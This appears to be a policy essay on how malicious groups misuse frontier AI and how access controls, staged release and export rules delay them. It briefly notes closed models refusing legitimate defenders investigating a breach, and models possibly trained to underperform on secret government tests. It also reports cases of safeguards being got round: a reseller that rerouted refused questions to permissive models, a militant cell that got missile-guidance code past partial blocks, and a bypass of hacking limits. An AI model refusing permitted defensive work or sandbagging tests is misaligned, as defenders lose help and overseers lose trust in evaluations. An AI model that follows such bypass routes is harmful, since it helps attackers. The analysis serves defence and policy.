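Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for data theft, stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, they took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A lone French-speaking activist, running Claude on stolen keys, used a previously undocumented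 flaw to break into at least four websites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions.

These attackers did serious damage by stealing data and money, but they didn't kill anyone. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes, which is closer to physical harm, though extortionists' claims warrant some caution. To cause a catastrophe, a group would have to get from a company's databases to the equipment that runs a power grid or a water system, and understand that equipment well enough to cause lasting damage. A model could help with much of this too, but criminals who want a ransom have little reason to try it.

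Guru and colleagues found that banned hackers had also been using Claude in more worrying ways over time. Among 832 accounts, the share whose behaviour they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. But only 54 accounts (about 6%) used the model to move through a network after breaking in, while 69% used it to develop hacking tools and other capabilities. The ratings don't measure whether attacks succeeded, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

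All of these cases involve Claude, a closed model, so none is a confirmed case of a non-state group doing serious damage with an open-weight model. Anthropic's records couldn't show such a case, because they cover only people who use its service.

### Rockets and viruses

A model's help to a malicious group can be limited, as a case in northern Yemen shows. Anthropic found that a cell there was using Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and for missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, as in a small engineering team. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

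The cell then fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, its members returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. They already had hardware and expertise, so the model mainly replaced software engineers. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon before it banned them, but by then they had built a simulation toolkit that they could run without Claude.

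The same report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. In May 2026, one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The project was meant for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to American models, and banned the accounts. The operator returned within days and changed the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

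In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. But Anthropic's filters limited the work to its weakest models, and the project was still at an early stage. Someone using a different reseller took about an hour to have Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on another family of viruses.

Neither the companies nor the press can easily say how dangerous such cases are. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the cases provided "evidence of capability" but couldn't show that anyone would use that capability to make weapons. In Anthropic's report, that caveat applies to its model tests, not to these cases. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that a 30-day review found about 35 separate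 pieces of worrying research, and that Anthropic considers the risk of biological and chemical weapons low but not zero.

These scientists were already trained, rather than novices whom a model had turned into virologists, and at least some had institutional support. If their work is a guide, few people are well placed to misuse a model in biology, and a group like Aum would have to persuade most of them to give up their careers. Aum did recruit some scientists, but its biological weapons still didn't work.

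### Why hacking is easier to automate

Hacking and biology differ most in how quickly an attacker can learn from failure. A model that writes a faulty exploit can run it, read the error and try again within minutes. A biologist may wait days or weeks for a result, use up materials that are hard to replace and then have to guess what went wrong.

Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. A hacker who makes 100 attempts in a week has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A laboratory group that needs six weeks for each attempt can make eight in a year, which gives it about an 8% chance. In reality, a group that doesn't understand its mistake may repeat it all eight times, so help finding the mistake could be more useful than help with the original plan.

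Cyberattacks are also easier to scale up than biological attacks. A hacker with a working exploit and enough computing power can use it against thousands of companies at once. A group that has learned to grow a microbe has to buy more equipment and train more people to expand, and each purchase or recruit raises the chance of detection.

However, a single success could do far more harm in biology than in hacking. To cause a catastrophe, a hacker may have to break into many systems and keep them down while defenders restore them from backups. A contagious pathogen would keep spreading after its makers had stopped work. Even modest help, such as the laboratory trial found, can therefore matter a great deal if it slightly raises a tiny chance of success.

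The gap between the two may also narrow. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, partly because future users could connect a model to tools that automate laboratory work. Machines could then do some of the work that the study's novices lacked the practical skill to do. The group would still need access to those machines and to dangerous materials, and the suppliers of either could ask what they were for.

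## What access controls change

An access control delays a malicious group only if it slows the route that the group would otherwise take. Suppose a group could steal a model's weights after nine months of trying, get a working account on the model after two months, or download an equally good open-weight model after four. The group's lag is then the smallest of the three:

L = min(L_theft, L_account, L_open) = min(9, 2, 4) = 2 months

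If the developer protects its weights so well that stealing them would take two years, the lag stays at two months, because the group would use an account instead. If the developer closes the account route, the lag rises to four months, when the group can use the open-weight release. More spending on the developer's own security then doesn't lengthen the lag unless somebody slows that release. If defenders need ten months to prepare, as in the earlier examples, closing the account route cuts the exposure window (d − L) from eight months to six.

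The most direct way to get access to a frontier model differs between groups. For an employee of the developer, it may be stealing the model, and for a teenager with a parent's credit card, it is probably opening an account.

### Guarded weights and staged release

Good security can keep a cult, a criminal syndicate or an insider from stealing a model's weights, but in the example this protection stops mattering in month four, when an equivalent open-weight model is released. A single theft is also enough to defeat weight security for good, because a developer can't recall a stolen file the way it can close a hijacked account.

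Staged release means giving a new model to vetted users first and to everyone else later, or never. Anthropic's Glasswing programme began with about 50 organisations, and on 2 June 2026 the company said it would offer Mythos to 150 more, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. OpenAI's Daybreak is a similar programme for security work.

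Staged release can both delay attackers and give defenders a head start. The table shows a model that reaches the dangerous capability in January. The assumptions are that a malicious group can get an account on the day of general release, that nobody steals the weights or publishes an equivalent before May, and that defenders can't start work without the model.

| What the developer does | L | d | Exposure window |
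|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model to everyone in January | 0 | 10 | 10 months |
| Keeps it from everyone until May | 4 | 14 | 10 months |
| Gives it to defenders in January and everyone else in May | 4 | 10 | 6 months |
| Does the same, and helps defenders fix what they find | 4 | 7 | 3 months |

Keeping the model from everyone moves the window from January–November to May–March but doesn't shorten it. Defenders gain nothing because they are delayed by the same four months as the attackers. But for defences that don't require the model, such as stockpiling masks, the second row would be as good as the third.

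Adding partners brings in more defenders but also gives outsiders more ways to get in. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance of letting a malicious group use the model from the start. The chance of at least one leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. If a leak cuts the group's lag from four months to zero and defenders need ten months, then with 50 organisations the group has the capability for an average of 7.6 months before defenders are ready. If the extra 150 organisations cut the defenders' time to eight months, that average is 7.5 months, so the added risk of a leak cancels nearly all of the benefit of faster defence. The odds are invented, and it is pessimistic to assume that every leak reaches a malicious group. Still, a developer needs to improve its checks on partners as it expands its programme. The unauthorised route to Mythos opened at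 a contractor when the programme was at its smallest.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, studied the same problem for the outside organisations that test closed models. Their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
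- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

The last is easy to overlook but also easy to fix, since a developer can make every account expire on a set date. Hurel and colleagues also recommend giving each outsider only the access the job requires. A hospital that wants to scan its own software, for example, doesn't need to see the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, based their severity ratings on expert judgement rather than counts of real incidents.

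### Checks on accounts and copying

Identity checks make it harder to open an account under a false name. They probably work better against a lone individual who would otherwise sign up with their own card than against criminals, who can buy someone else's account at a discount. Developers therefore also have to monitor what people do after they sign in.

Monitoring matters most for slow projects. In the earlier example, the developer had a 30% chance each month of noticing the group, so the group had a 12% chance of lasting six months on one account. Raising the monthly chance of detection to 50% would cut that to under 2%. But a 50% monthly chance is only about 2% a night, and one night may be enough to produce a working exploit.

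Prosecution can add some deterrence. Section 4 of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter an extortionist who wants to spend the money, but is unlikely to deter a cult that expects the world to end.

Limits on distillation mostly hold back rival companies. They help against a malicious group indirectly, by delaying the open-weight models that the group would download. If the limits postponed the next comparable release from month four to month six, the six-month window would shrink to four months. Nobody has measured the delay. It may be small, because a company can distil whichever frontier model has the weakest checks, and the accused Chinese companies allegedly used models from four American developers.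 Collected answers are also easy to copy, so blocking the accounts afterwards doesn't undo the collection.

### Tests before open release

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a test can affect the decision only if it comes first. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model in stages, and only as far as they can show is safe. In July 2025 they found no common standard for judging this. Meta had just published its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety rules. Özcan and colleagues also point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after minimal testing.

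The least cautious capable developer therefore sets the lag. If five developers have equivalent models and each has an independent 80% chance of holding its model back, the chance that all five do so is about 33%, and with ten developers it falls to about 11%. A shared standard would help mainly by making these decisions less independent, so that a result that led one developer to hold back its model would lead the others to do the same.

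A test also has to be able to stop a release. Kimi K3's weights came out on schedule after the government tests, and Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would shorten a six-month window by only half a month.

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. A licence is even less likely to deter a group planning mass murder.

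### Cloud customers and chips

Few groups own the 32 chips that Hyperstack needed for K3, so most would have to rent them or use another company's copy of the model. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and refuse suspicious ones. In a July 2026 letter, American technology start-ups argued that people normally reach even open models of this size through companies that can verify customers, keep logs and limit use.

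That is a fair description of K3, but it leaves out smaller models, some of which run on a home computer without any cloud company's knowledge. A refused customer can also try another provider, perhaps in another country. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) think organised criminals and enthusiasts are unlikely to be the main misusers of frontier AI, because running it requires so much infrastructure and skill. At $64 an hour, with published instructions, that barrier looks lower than they suggest. They also mention that lone operators and unskilled teams already use AI to scale up conventional attacks.

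A cloud company can notice a customer training a frontier model much more easily than one renting a few dozen chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 accelerators, so a customer who rents 64 of them is using about one in 8,600 and looks like any start-up. The training run described earlier would take 161,000 chips for 90 days, which would be impossible to overlook.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its chip controls with an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, also announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A chip's location can show that it was smuggled, but not what a renter is using it for.

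Export controls on chips are aimed at countries, above all China. They do little directly to stop a small group, which may already be in the United States or Europe, where it can buy or rent the chips legally. The controls could delay such a group indirectly if they slow the Chinese companies that publish leading open-weight models. How much they slow those companies depends on how governments apply the controls. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, one of the companies that US agencies later accused of distillation. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

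Such large numbers make small leaks hard to prevent. If one in 10,000 of those chips leaked, that would be 88 chips, more than the 64 that Moonshot recommends for serving K3. A leak of that size would hardly affect the balance between the United States and China, but it would be enough for a malicious group to run the model.

Enforcement has also been slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months and that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. If a diverted cluster runs for a year before anyone acts, its users can download several generations of open-weight models in that time.

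Export controls also don't prevent theft, and there were thefts of data-centre hardware in 2026. Four stolen servers with eight H100s each would be enough to run K3. Each server can draw about ten kilowatts and needs strong cooling, which would make them awkward to hide, but a gang could manage that in an industrial unit. Renting the same machines for a few hours a week is still much easier, so theft would mainly attract a group that wanted no record of its use. To train a frontier model, a group would have to steal all the chips in an entire data centre.

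### When the harm depends on a lead

All of these controls can delay harm that requires only a fixed level of capability, though chip controls do so mostly indirectly. Closing accounts or delaying downloads does little against a group that needs a lead over everyone else, because accounts and downloads would not have given it that lead. Protecting unreleased weights and secret methods matters more, as does limiting large training clusters. Since a small outside group lacks such a cluster anyway, these controls matter most against a rival company or a state, or a small group sponsored by one.

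Insiders are the exception, because when a developer holds a model back for four months, its own senior staff have access to it four months before the public. The delay shortens the exposure window for a biological attack, but somebody inside the company could also use it to seize power. Staged release is a compromise, since it gives the model to some organisations that could notice and resist a takeover. Its value depends on how independent those organisations are of the developer.

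### What governments have done

The US government first tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

Trump's order of June 2026 took a voluntary approach. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies had to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. In the White House text, the 30 days come before this staged release begins, although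 Business Standard described them as coming before public release. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for publishing models.

The 30-day review may have little effect on the exposure window. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter review because companies could run it alongside their other preparations and wouldn't have to delay releases. If he is right, the review adds nothing to an attacker's lag. It can still shorten the time defenders need if officials use the month to start fixing things.

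Another part of the order sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Whether this works will depend on staff. CISA, which handles much of the government's civilian cyber defence, is less able to detect and respond to attacks after recent cuts, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

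The framework has two larger gaps. Its classified test measures only hacking, so it could miss a model that is exceptional at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking. The framework also covers only developers who agree to take part, and a Chinese company that publishes its weights has little reason to join.

Officials finished the framework in August, but outsiders can't tell what it requires. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of its details were still confidential that month, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had not published it by 10 September. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners.

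The European Union has stronger formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the code concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterward. A recall could make European companies stop offering a model, but a group that had already downloaded it would keep its copy.

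On 3 December, six companies that had signed a White House AI accord in September agreed on dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent board committee is to aim to review compliance by then. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so they mainly defend against the models themselves, though an auditor may also notice weak security or an employee with too much access.

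Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
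- The draft SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside companies, let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE bill the strongest but worry about its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. That delay is more than four times Epoch's estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models, so a model at the frontier when the bill passed would probably have a downloadable equivalent before those measures took effect.

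Possibly none of the bills will pass soon. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump can veto bills, and most need 60 votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives chip export controls some of the best odds, because both parties support them. But export controls are among the measures that would affect a small malicious group least directly.

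### Defenders whom closed models refuse

A model's safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect. An investigator who asks a model what an intruder's code does can look much like an attacker who wants help improving it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in because closed models had refused to help it investigate.

In a joint statement that month, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading closed-model developers hadn't signed the statement when it was first published.

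A developer can give verified defenders a version of its model that refuses less. Glasswing and Daybreak do this for some organisations, and the June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access too. This works well if the defenders have signed up in advance. A hospital that applies during an attack is probably too late, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took over one company's cloud systems in about three hours. Many small organisations also have no one who would know to apply. For them, an open-weight model that a security contractor already has on its own machines may be the only practical help, so any rule that delays open release has a real drawback.

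### Countries that can lose access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, DW reported. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model. Kahn (2026) reported that the restriction included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

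The government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available abroad again with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski, who reconstructed these dates, say that businesses using the models stopped in the middle of tasks and that customers of the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment.

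The June order had ruled out using its framework to create licences, but the Commerce Department used a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A developer could therefore cooperate fully with the voluntary framework and still lose permission to serve most of the world.

The suspension had little demonstrable effect as a control on malicious groups. It lasted 19 days, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A rule based on nationality also wouldn't cover an American group. The suspension would have stopped anyone who was using the bypass to hack, and the tighter safeguards may have been worth having. But developers can tighten safeguards without cutting off allied governments.

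French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid to build its own system. Few countries can do the same with frontier AI, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for it.

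Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a measure once they have shown that it works, so June may not have been an aberration, even though access returned within weeks and the companies need their foreign customers. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees in advance, use at least two suppliers, and keep a capable open-weight model on their own machines, so that losing a closed model would weaken their defences without removing them. For a country with little money, they think that basic security, such as installing patches promptly, gives more protection than training a model.

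Their advice conflicts with the controls on open release. A country can store a published model as insurance only if someone publishes one, and a malicious group can download the same file. Reports in July that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models made the problem worse, because a country could then depend on American decisions for both its main model and its fallback. Developers could reduce the conflict by sharing weights privately with allied governments, but each extra copy would be another target for thieves, and RAND advises keeping as few copies as possible.

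### Power in a few hands

Access controls also determine who has the most capable AI, and a few companies and the US government currently largely make that decision. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. His worry has some basis, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before Mythos appeared. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it.

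In 2015, Altman proposed countering concentrated power by giving AI to everyone, but that would also narrow the gap between leading developers and a group that wants to make a pathogen.

Supporters of access controls reply that a few holders are easier to supervise than millions, but this helps only if somebody does supervise them. Outside auditors, government testers inside companies, an independent board committee and wider lists of trusted partners could each help. But the accord's auditors have not started yet, and the companies themselves will hire them. Woodward and Rogoyski ask governments to publish the criteria and process they use to restrict a model. Publishing them would barely weaken security, because a malicious group would gain almost nothing from knowing how officials choose which hospitals get access. It would also let a company that lost its access challenge the decision.
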